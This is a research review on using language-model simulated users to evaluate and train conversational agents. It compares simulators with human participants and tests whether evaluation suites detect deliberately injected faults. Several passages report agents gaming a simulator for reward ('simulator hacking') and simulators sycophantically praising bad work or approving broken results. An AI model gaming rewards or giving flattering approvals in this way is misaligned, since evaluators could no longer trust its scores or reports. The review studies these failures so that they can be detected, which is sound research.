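| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The sorting alone could produce an error of about 11.7 points, but the difference between the two groups' errors is much harder to explain that way, since both groups did the same tasks.

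The cause is unclear. The study included only White participants who said they mostly spoke the standard dialect and Black participants who said they mostly spoke the vernacular one, so the data can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The agent took the right action with wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with the second group and 25.2% with the first. It may have misread the second group's messages, or they may have given it different details.

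The gap between the dialects grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. But the oldest group of vernacular speakers had only 22 people, and the fall from 41.0% to 33.4% within that dialect could be due to chance. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

A simulator with one fixed way of writing can't match groups with different success rates. The simulated average of 50% was almost right for one US group but 11 points too high for the other, a difference that the US average doesn't show.

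Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city lowered the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the same method raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans. The researchers re-sorted the tasks each time, so these changes may be due more to the sorting than to the names.

### Whether people rank assistants the same way

Both τ-bench studies used a single agent with people, so they can't test rankings. Two other studies compared several assistants.

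For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models. In half of them the model helped with a mathematics problem, and in the other half it helped write a document such as an email or a blog post. The people chose a problem or topic that interested them and rated the model from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in simulated conversations, and a second copy of it rated the models.

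With a basic prompt that had it think before writing, GPT-4o wrote long, polite messages, averaging 89.5 words in the mathematics task, compared with 15.5 for people. Dou and colleagues then added a profile of each user, with details such as message length, feedback style, and what the user knew or wanted. They compared the average simulated and human ratings for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. Adding the profiles raised the rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of ratings put the combinations in the same order, from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

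When GPT-4o rated the assistants from the real conversations, its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.83 in mathematics and 0.89 for documents, so the simulated conversations were almost as informative as the real ones for mathematics. Changing the simulator's model had less effect than adding a profile, since three other models with the same profiles reached a correlation of about 0.73 in mathematics.

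These correlations may be too optimistic. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the real conversation whose rating the simulation was supposed to reproduce, so the profile may contain traces of how that conversation went. The document task was also easy to rank in one respect, because people gave seven of the nine assistants similar ratings and only Microsoft's two small Phi-3 models stood out. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, 17 of them got interaction scores between 8.82 and 9.10 in the document task. The study doesn't show whether people would agree with an order based on such small differences.

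*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used the same conversations to test simulators trained to give ratings. Their ratings correlated better with the human ratings than prompted models' ratings did. The simulators only read and rated the real conversations, so the test doesn't show how well they would conduct their own.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, one had additional training on all participants' earlier ratings, one had also learned from the participant's own ratings, and one got a written description of the participant. GPT-4o then played every participant in the same experiment, prompted with that person's demographic details and own statements.

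People most preferred the assistant trained on their own ratings, followed by the one trained on everyone's ratings, the standard one, and the one with a description. Simulated participants produced the same order, and the assistants' strengths estimated from their choices had a correlation of 0.98 with those estimated from people's choices. This agreement is impressive but based on only four assistants. Both groups liked longer answers, and the two trained assistants wrote the longest, so this shared preference may explain part of the agreement.

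The simulation predicted individual preferences poorly. It picked a person's favourite in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. A person's own numerical ratings and ranking agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of cases. A simulator can therefore get the average right and still be almost useless for predicting what a particular person will like.

In Dou and colleagues' data, individual ratings are hard to predict because two people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant gave ratings more than one point apart in 41.9% of cases.

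### A deliberately bad shop assistant

A simulator may rank a good assistant above a bad one and still react to the bad one differently from how people do. This matters most during development, when new versions of an agent sometimes behave badly. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 897 paid participants, who shopped for clothes in 4,146 conversations. About 80% of the tasks went to a helpful assistant, and the rest went to one that misinterpreted keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a worse search. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn. The average frustration score was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the helpful one, and the average satisfaction score was 0.23 with the bad assistant and 0.38 with the helpful one.

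Meshi and colleagues compared three simulated shoppers built from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which included an instruction to leave if it got too annoyed. The second also saw similar human conversations as examples, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. All the human data came from shoppers who had used the good assistant, but these two simulators were then tested with the bad one. Both became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompt-only simulator stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", according to a summary also titled *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

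Since simulators can't report feelings, a language model judged the frustration from the text. Its judgements agreed only weakly with the participants' own reports. Human observers matched those reports no better, and agreed much more with the model than with the participants. The experiment therefore shows that these simulators sound frustrated at the right moments, which is probably what matters for an agent that only sees text. The experiment included only one kind of bad assistant and didn't test whether better reactions lead to more accurate scores.

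A classifier trained on conversations with human and simulated users told the two apart with 99% accuracy, and one that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 92%. The two simulators that had adapted well to the bad assistant were as easy to identify as the third. But a classifier can use any difference, including flawless grammar, and many such differences may not affect an agent's success.

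### Medical advice

The largest failure of simulated users was in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of a patient with everyday symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

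On their own, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who consulted the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

Information was lost at two points. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the participant mentioned more later in only 7 of those. The models still suggested a relevant condition in about two thirds of all conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their answer.

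Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, prompted to act as a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. A test with simulated patients alone would have made the assistants look much more useful than they were. Two likely reasons are that GPT-4o's medical knowledge still affects its replies and that it copies symptoms from the description more completely than people do.

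The simulated patients were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, they chose the right action either in all ten conversations or in none. Their results did not show which scenarios would be hard for people. Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the human success rate from the simulated one, which would have a slope of 1 if the simulation were accurate. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

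The first set of slopes looks worse than it is. If simulated scores jump between 0 and 100% while human scores stay between 20% and 60%, the slope can't exceed 0.4, even if exactly the same scenarios are hard in both. The second set is more damaging, because a slope near zero means the simulated scores did not help predict the human ones. But all the slopes are imprecise, because there were only ten scenarios per assistant.

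Replacing models with people doesn't always change the result. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a person or a model carries out tasks in a simulated world with the help of an assistant. Success rates with four models in this role were close to those with people. For the assistant the researchers examined in detail, models and people agreed about as well as people agreed with each other. Only three people took part, which is too few to show much about how people differ. But the results fit the idea that simulators do better in roles where success depends on carrying out steps than in roles where people must decide what to say.

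### What paid role-players can stand for

Most of these comparisons take the participants as the standard, although people paid to play customers are not quite real customers. They do show how people type, how much they reveal at once, what they misunderstand and how they react to a clumsy reply, and they are clearly better evidence of these things than a model is.

These studies are less reliable evidence about how often a real customer would succeed. In one task from *Lost in Simulation*, the customer's card has too little credit for an order. The customer should ask about splitting the payment, then cancelling the most expensive item, then switching everything to the cheapest version, and finally cancelling the order. A real customer would know what they wanted, but a participant has to remember somebody else's list of wishes and may fail the task by skipping one.

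Such mistakes are common. When the researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, they blamed the user alone for 62.2% and 40.0% of them, respectively. In *CUEing User Simulators*, people caused only 21% of the failures. The studies used different versions of the benchmark and assigned blame differently, so the true share of failures caused by people is uncertain. If it is high, the success rate with role-players understates the rate with real customers, and simulators exaggerate an agent's ability by less than the 14 points reported in *Sim2Real*.

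Other differences have the opposite effect. Participants are paid to finish, whereas real customers can give up. Participants also lose nothing if the agent books the wrong flight. Bean and colleagues note that their volunteers didn't feel the urgency and stress of people with life-threatening symptoms. People on recruitment websites are also used to following written instructions on a screen, unlike many customers.

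Researchers can make role-playing more natural. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) rewrites τ²-bench tasks for people. It removes directions about the customer's manner, such as being mysterious and unwilling to reveal much, but keeps every goal and constraint that success depends on. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) assigns no goal. Participants choose something they once bought on Amazon, and the assistant has to work out what it is. The goal is therefore familiar to participants, though they have already made the purchase. The researchers then build a simulated user for the same item.

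### Where simulators remain useful

Bean and colleagues conclude that safety testing of medical assistants has to move away from simulations and towards diverse, real users. *Sim2Real* describes simulators as still valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. Its 31 simulators had more than 15,000 conversations with the agent, about thirty times as many as the human participants had. In SimulatorArena, a mathematics conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with a profile-based simulator. Simulated tests are also easier to repeat, because a researcher can rerun the same model with the same prompt as long as the provider still offers the model, but can't recruit the same people in the same state of mind.

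*Sim2Real* therefore recommends using simulators to compare agents broadly and people for a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. Evaluators should then report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. Simulators work well for finding agents that fail often, comparing many versions and repeating a test after each change. Gains from training against a simulator should also be tested with people, given the result of Suh and colleagues' study with 283 people.

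The number of conversations with people that a study needs depends on the size of the difference it has to confirm. If two agents have success rates around 60% and differ by 10 points, distinguishing them reliably takes about 200 conversations with each, or roughly $1,100 per agent at SimulatorArena's price. If they differ by 5 points, it takes about 800 conversations and $4,300 per agent. A check with 50 human conversations can reveal that an agent confuses or annoys people, but it can't confirm which of two agents with similar success rates is better.

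## Tests that damage a simulator on purpose

Checking every simulator against people is expensive, so researchers may approve one because it scores well on a metric such as the User-Sim Index. But such a metric can fail to detect a fault that would distort the evaluation's results. Researchers can test the metric by giving a simulator a known fault and seeing whether its score falls.

The method comes from the evaluation of machine-written text. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) devised 34 types of change, each of which damages one quality of a text. For example, they replaced Cameron with Kate in a sentence naming the director of Titanic, which should lower the score from a metric that measures factual correctness. They also asked people how much each change lowered their own rating. For several types of damage, the 25 metrics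 they tested disagreed with the human ratings.

*MirrorBench* (2026) takes a simpler approach. Its judge also compares human messages with human messages and simulated ones with simulated ones. These comparisons give readers reference points for the judge's scores, but they don't show which faults the judge misses.

### Replaying a session with and without a fault

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, applied the method to simulated users. They started from real sessions in which people and agents worked together on projects such as web apps, games and logos. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session and wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements, manner and conditions for stopping. One profile describes a gamer with no coding background who writes tersely and wants to change settings without opening files.

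OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then played this user with a new agent. The replay began with the real user's first message and files, and ended when the simulated user stopped or after 30 turns. The researchers ran a sound version and a faulty version of each replay, with the same opening and the same agent. Each version had a fresh workspace, so the two conversations could develop differently.

For pair i, let dᵢ be the metric's score for the sound replay minus its score for the faulty one. The paired win rate is

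W = (number of pairs with dᵢ > 0 + half the number with dᵢ = 0) / number of pairs

A metric that doesn't distinguish between the versions has a win rate of about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues count a fault as detected if the 95% confidence interval for the average drop lies entirely above zero. In a second test, they compare groups of 100 replays in 200 random draws, and the sound group has to score higher in about 97.5% of them. A suite counts as detecting the fault if any of its metrics passes either test.

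### Ten faults, five suites

Zhou and colleagues tested adapted versions of four existing suites and then one of their own. SimulatorArena and *Sim2Real* come from the human studies described above. VISTA checks whether a simulated user is consistent with its goal, profile and knowledge. SWE-Together is built from developers' sessions with coding agents and measures, among other things, how many of the real user's requests the simulated user makes. For the new suite, the last column gives the highest win rate on single replays among its three main metrics for individual users.

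| Fault | Change to the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together | Win rate, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more warmly | no | no | no | 0.54 |
| Grudge | Stays dissatisfied, because the profile treats anger at the original agent as a character trait | yes | yes | yes | 0.55 |
| Approving broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts | yes | no | no | 0.63 |
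| Stopping early | Gets about half as many turns as the real user | no | no | yes | 0.56 |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | yes | yes | yes | 0.53 |
| Changed goal | Wants, for example, a case analysis instead of a court petition | no | yes | no | 0.67 |
| Lost requirements | Has a profile without the user's firm requirements | no | no | yes | 0.60 |
| Changed style | Writes, for example, like a bureaucrat | yes | no | yes | 0.70 |
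| Co-debugging | Diagnoses faults and proposes patches | yes | yes | yes | 0.68 |
| Changed language | Switches language after the first message | yes | yes | no | 0.75 |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, VISTA detected five and *Sim2Real* detected none. The new suite detected all ten, but it detected favouritism only by ranking the agents, since the 0.54 in the table could be due to chance.

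The counts exaggerate some differences. *Sim2Real* produces a single index for a whole group, so it could pass only the group test. Its index was higher for the sound group in 91% of draws when the fault was a changed style and in 86% when it was co-debugging, and larger groups might have made these differences clear enough to count as detections. Suites with many metrics also have more chances to pass by luck. If eight independent metrics were all insensitive to a fault, at least one would still pass a test of this kind about 18% of the time. Most of the detections are too clear to be explained by luck, but SWE-Together's detection of lost requirements is marginal, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.035.

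The metrics failed more seriously when simulated users were made to approve broken work. Zhou and colleagues combined each suite's metrics into an overall score, and on SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, practically every group of these uncritical users scored higher than every sound group. This is partly because some of the metrics measure how well the agent did. SWE-Together, for example, counts corrections and signs of frustration, and a user who accepts everything produces few of either. Such counts are useful for rating agents, but they reward the wrong behaviour when researchers use them to choose a simulator.

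### A simulated user with a favourite

Favouritism is hard to find in a single conversation because the simulated user keeps the right goal, requirements and writing style. It is only kinder to the agent than it should be, which a reader can't see without knowing how it treats other agents. Zhou and colleagues report that the fault still changed agents' scores and ranks.

Leniency towards one agent is also the fault that most directly undermines a fair comparison. It is mainly an interaction, and it adds the whole bonus to that agent's lead. Leniency towards every agent is mostly a simulator effect and largely cancels out, although weak agents gain more from it because they have more errors to excuse. A simulator may also favour one agent without being instructed to, if it prefers the work of models from its own family.

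The new suite detected favouritism by comparing the simulator's ranking of agents with a reference ranking. It measures agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of agent pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Favouritism lowered tau by 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. When the ranking was based on SimulatorArena's ratings, tau fell by nearly as much, 0.03, but the interval reached zero, so that test did not detect the favouritism.

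Both drops are small partly because favouring one agent affects few pairs. The nine agents in Zhou and colleagues' later comparison of simulators, for example, form 36 pairs, and only eight would include the favourite. Reversing one pair changes tau by 0.056. Favouritism can also leave ranking agreement no lower if the sound simulator had ranked that agent too low, because the extra praise moves it towards its correct place.

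### Three levels of agreement

Zhou and colleagues organise their suite into three levels. The first is the agreement on rankings. A judge model labels each of the user's reactions, and the satisfaction in a conversation is

accepts + stops − corrections − rejections

The suite adds these up for each agent, divides by the number of reactions and ranks the agents by the result. In one pair of ordinary replays, a user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and banner. One agent delivered both images and the other delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both packages "perfect".

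The second level is likeness to the user population. It compares how often simulated and real users do things such as report a bug or add a task:

100 × Σ min(simulated share, real share), summed over the types of action

The score is 100 if the shares are identical. Other measures at this level cover message length and similar habits, how much more often users complain after an agent's error, and how much of a conversation's information comes from the user.

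The third level is faithfulness to the individual. Judge models check whether the simulated user keeps the real person's goal, requirements and manner. In one replay, the simulated user decided that 1920 × 1080 was good enough for WhatsApp, although its profile required 8K resolution.

Faithfulness is hard to judge when the new agent makes different suggestions. In another replay, the simulated user planned a YouTube channel about internet mysteries, whereas the real user had chosen alternate history. VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks for keeping the goal, but the new suite found a major departure. Zhou and colleagues consider the full marks a mistake. But the real user had only asked for an interesting niche, and took up the idea of alternate history while talking with the original agent. They might have chosen internet mysteries if another agent had suggested them.

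Research on search engines supports separating the levels. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes an earlier method by Labhishetty and Zhai that checks whether a simulator ranks two systems in their known order. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared this kind of ranking agreement with measures of realism. The correlations ranged in strength from only 0.22 to 0.43 across two datasets, though some reached 0.75 in one of them. *AutoSim* (2026) attributes its simulator's agreement with an official ranking to the model's ability to judge whether a document is relevant, rather than to the persona, which makes the simulator behave more like a person.

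### Using the metrics as filters

Researchers may also want to discard bad replays. This is harder than comparing two versions of the same session, because a faulty replay of an easy session can score higher than a sound replay of a difficult one. Zhou and colleagues measured how well scores separate sound replays from faulty ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound replay scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one.

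When all the favoured agent's replays were faulty, ranking agreement separated sound groups from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. A threshold that accepted 5% of the faulty groups accepted 98% of the sound ones, compared with 10% for the best existing suite. A threshold set at the same 5% accepted only 32% of the sound groups when half the replays were faulty, and 4% when a tenth were.

Partial faults could raise the new suite's scores. When a quarter of the replays approved broken work, the measure of users' actions had an AUROC of 0.14, so it usually scored the contaminated group higher than the sound one. When all the replays were faulty, its AUROC was 1.00. The sound simulator's users probably complained more than real people do, so a few uncritical users brought the average closer to the human average. Zhou and colleagues give a similar reason for the population level's failure on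 early stopping. Their sound simulator's conversations ran longer than those of real users, so cutting them short made the population look more realistic.

For single replays, the new suite's best metric, manner, distinguished sound replays from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.62. A threshold that passed 5% of faulty replays rejected 90% of sound ones. The same metric reached 0.90 when comparing real sessions with faulty replays, but this doesn't show that it finds faults well, because much of the difference could come from recognising that a model wrote the text.

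### Six simulators

Zhou and colleagues then applied their suite to six simulators on 351 real sessions with 348 users in 23 languages. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three levels:

| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
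| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to imitate users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best at all three levels. The one that ranked agents best was less faithful to individuals than the three profile-based simulators. Those three may have an advantage at the individual level because their profiles list the goal, requirements and manner tested at that level.

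The lead of SimulatorArena's method over the Sonnet 5 simulator in ranking agents is uncertain. The method had a tau of 0.67 and the simulator 0.44, so they put 30 and 26 of the 36 agent pairs in the reference order. With only nine agents, unrelated rankings would produce tau values with a standard deviation of about 0.27, so a difference of four pairs is weak evidence.

Rankings are also easier to reproduce when the agents' success rates differ widely. In *GAUGE*, the main judge model ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, and in fewer than 1% of pairs whose rates were far apart.

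### Damaging the agent instead

The reference ranking in this comparison is based on real users' satisfaction, which the same judge model labelled in about 1,000 separate sessions per agent. A simulator that matched it perfectly would rank agents by how well they please users, which may differ from how good their work is.

*GAUGE* tested whether satisfaction ratings fall when a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent is deliberately made worse, using settings such as a step limit. The success rate fell from 66% for the good versions to 5% for the worst, but satisfaction ratings hardly changed. In a separate sample of 150 conversations rated by three people, 57.5% of those rated satisfying had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate of the whole sample.

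These raters read other people's customer-service conversations. The users in Zhou and colleagues' sessions could open the files they had asked for, so their satisfaction may better reflect the quality of the work. A reference based on checked results would still be safer where one exists.

### Instructed faults and natural ones

A model told to misbehave may overdo it, as Zhu and colleagues found when they told simulated customers to be upset. Zhou and colleagues' front-loading user, for example, states every requirement in its first two messages. In a test in Jain and Sandhu's *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulator with no such instruction volunteered only its name and phone number before the agent asked. A metric that detects the instructed front-loading could miss this milder form. Zhu and colleagues also found that commands alone can make a model exaggerate a trait, while quotations from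 real users show it how strongly to express the trait. Faults built from recorded examples might therefore be more realistic.

Human raters who saw both versions picked out the faulty one only 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. This suggests that most of the faults were not crude, but it could also mean that the instruction often changed little, which would leave a metric with nothing to detect. The raters' answers are also hard to interpret because, even for changed language, which should be obvious, two raters gave the same answer for only 10% of pairs.

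The results might differ with another model, because GPT-5.6 Terra generated both versions of every replay and models differ in how strongly they respond to the same instruction. The sound version also had faults. In the comparison of simulators, Terra included code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did, so telling it to act as a co-debugger exaggerated a tendency it already had.

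The perfect score of ten also needs qualifying, because Zhou and colleagues designed their suite in response to the gaps that these faults had revealed. This is like testing an agent with the simulator it trained against. The existing suites were not designed around these faults, and some were built for quite different tasks, such as tutoring or returning a purchase. A fairer comparison would fix all the metrics first and then have other researchers choose new faults.

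Natural mistakes can serve the same purpose if code can identify them. Jain and Sandhu had a judge model check simulated τ²-bench customers against a list of criteria. In the telecom tasks, they also compared the customers' actions on the mock phone with the actions each task required. The customer skipped a required action in 54 of 658 conversations. In 23 of those 54, the judge passed the customer on every criterion.

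## Training against one simulator and testing against others

A fault in a simulated user can do more harm in training than in a test, because an agent can learn to exploit the fault over thousands of conversations. This is called simulator hacking, and it raises the agent's reward without a matching gain in ability. Researchers therefore also test trained agents with simulators that were not used in training.

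### Precedents in spoken-dialogue research

Researchers ran such tests long before language models were used to simulate users. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, built three statistical user models from 697 recorded conversations between people and travel-booking systems. The simplest, the bigram model, based the user's reply only on the system's last action. The most elaborate, the Pietquin model, also kept track of the user's goal. They trained a flight-booking policy against each model, with a reward of up to 50 points for each of four travel details, minus one point for each system action.

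The policy trained with the bigram model averaged 129.9 points when tested with that model, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system in the recordings. When tested with the Pietquin model, the same policy averaged only 62.9. The policies trained with the two better models still did well when tested with the bigram model.

Schatzmann and colleagues found the reason by examining the policies. The bigram-trained policy often just repeated a detail back to the user without asking anything. The bigram model replied anyway, but the Pietquin model usually stayed silent when the detail was correct, so the policy wasted turns waiting for an answer. All three policies also opened by asking for all four details at once, which would overload real callers. None of the user models simulated this overload, so testing the policies on each other's models couldn't reveal the problem.

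Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, repeated the exercise with six simulators for restaurant booking and added people. Some simulators followed hand-written rules and others had learned from recorded conversations, and they also differed in how they produced their sentences. The researchers trained one system with each, tested all 36 pairs, and had 100 crowdworkers try each system. The table gives success rates in percent, with partly solved problems counting half in the last column:

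| Simulator used in training | With the same simulator | Average with the other five | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 97.5 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Learned, template sentences | 99.0 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5 | 50.0 | 82.3 |
| Learned as a single network | 77.0 | 39.9 | 60.7 |

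The system that scored highest on its own simulator came fifth with people. The rank correlation with the human results was −0.09 for scores on a system's own simulator and 0.83 for average scores on the other simulators. Six systems is a small sample, and the other simulators exaggerated the differences between systems, but the average across those simulators was clearly the better guide. Shi and colleagues advise researchers who can't afford a human study to test on several types of simulator.

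They also explain why the learned simulators trained worse systems. These simulators mostly followed the common paths in the recordings and rarely asked for another option, so the systems got little practice with that request. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a 2018 survey, had already called it a common observation that policies overfitted to one simulator do badly with another or with people.

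### A customer that always answers the same way

Training against simulated users has since become common. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for language agents, treats it as a separate training paradigm, in which the simulated users range from cooperative to vague and emotional.

Zeng and colleagues, who trained the LOGIGEN agents, ran a separate experiment on simulator hacking. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on part of their customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other.

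Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. The model gives each possible next word a score zᵢ and picks word i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 0.1, the first word's probability rises to 99.9%. A customer at low temperature therefore gives nearly the same answer whenever the agent writes the same thing, and the agent can learn which wording gets which answer.

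The agent trained with the low-temperature customer gained reward faster and reached a higher reward level. It also kept its high scores on τ²-bench when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, its retail score peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the customer at a temperature of 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 stayed stable or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

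The fall is more informative than a low score would have been, because GPT-4.1 played an equally difficult customer at every step. Something the agent learned late in training must have made it worse with GPT-4.1, unless the fall was due to chance in that training run. The higher training reward is weaker evidence, because a predictable customer is also easier to learn from.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent found phrasings that got extra hints or more favourable replies from DeepSeek. They infer this from the curves and don't show a conversation where it happens. The reward came from comparing the final database with the correct one, so the agent would have needed the right information, or the customer's consent to the right action, to earn it. Pleasing the customer wouldn't have been enough.

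The same curves could also mean that the agent simply stopped asking for information that DeepSeek's customer always volunteered. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could count how often the customer volunteers information and how often the agent asks for it, both early and late in training. Schatzmann and colleagues analysed their policies in a similar way.

LOGIGEN's main result, a gain of 38.8 points on τ²-bench, comes from the matched setting, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in training and in the tests of both the untrained and the trained model. GPT-5's 80.0%, which the paper reports alongside the trained model's score, came from conversations with GPT-4.1. The final agent trained at a temperature of 1.0, the safer setting in the experiment, so much of its gain may well carry over to GPT-4.1, but the main results don't include that test.

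### How a simulator's errors add up

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, report more direct ways to exploit a simulator. Prompted simulators that had access to the correct answer sometimes accepted a wrong one or revealed the right one too early. Either mistake lets an agent do well without solving the task. In the paper's example, an agent proposes a bad edit to a document. A person would ask for a revision, but a sycophantic simulator praises the edit, so the agent learns to propose similar ones.

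Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on how far results with a simulator can be from results with real users. Let δᵢ be the average difference between the simulator's and the real user's probabilities for what happens next at turn i, H the number of turns, and R the largest possible reward per turn. For a fixed agent,

|J(real) − J(simulated)| ≤ R × Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed over i = 0, …, H − 1

where J is the expected total reward. An early error counts more because it changes every later turn. If δ is the same at each turn, the sum is δ × H(H + 1)/2, or 15δ for five turns and 210δ for twenty. Four times as many turns thus raise the limit fourteenfold.

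This quadratic growth depends on the agent receiving a reward at every turn. If the agent gets a single reward at the end, as many do, including the one in the paper's own algorithm, the same reasoning gives a limit of R × Σ δᵢ, which grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. Both formulas are upper limits, so the actual gap can be much smaller.

The limit holds for one fixed agent, and δ depends on which conversations that agent has. A simulator may be accurate in the conversations an untrained agent has but wrong in unusual ones. If its errors there increase the reward, training steers the agent towards those conversations. Checking the simulator before training can therefore miss the errors that matter most by the end of training.

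### Simulators built from one base model

Suh and colleagues trained assistants that differed only in the simulator used for training, tested each with the other simulators, and then had people try some of the assistants. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) had already argued for judging a simulator by the agents it produces. It called this the only fair way to compare a new simulator with the standard rule-based type, because researchers had often trained new simulators on much the same similarity measures they then used to evaluate them.

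Each of Suh and colleagues' assistants started as the same small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The training reward came from two judge models, which knew the simulated user's goal and scored whole conversations. All the simulators came from one larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

- Role-play 1 had only an instruction to play a user with a given goal.
- Role-play 2 began with a real person's first message and role-played from there.
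- Role-play 3 also had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user.
- For the fine-tuned simulator, the researchers trained the model further on messages that people had written in WildChat conversations.

A second fine-tuned simulator served only for testing. Its training messages came from a different period and from conversations with different chatbots. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with margins of error between 0.2 and 0.4 points:

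| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play 1 | Trained with role-play 2 | Trained with role-play 3 | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play 1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play 2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play 3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

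In the table, the ranking of two assistants depends on which simulator is used to test them. With role-play 1, the assistant trained on that simulator scores 88.5 and the one trained on role-play 2 scores 87.6. With the fine-tuned simulator, they score 72.9 and 78.2. Both differences are larger than the margins of error. The assistant trained on role-play 1 also scores lower with the other three simulators, so a team that tested only with role-play 1 would have picked the assistant that does worse with the other four.

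The margins of error account only for the choice of conversations. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator, so the 0.9-point lead might disappear if they repeated the training. The 5.3-point deficit is less likely to be due to chance.

All the simulators shared a base model, so differences in their instructions and training data were enough to cause the reversal. Two simulators from one model family can therefore differ enough to affect results, and a held-out simulator can expose overfitting even if it comes from the same family as the training simulator.

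Subtracting the untrained assistant's score in each row gives the gain from training. Training with role-play 1 added 20.0 points on that simulator and about 12 on each of the fine-tuned ones. About 60% of the gain therefore carried over, although the paper's abstract says that assistants trained this way "fail to generalize". Training with the fine-tuned simulator added 21.6 points on that simulator and 20.2 to 24.2 on the others.

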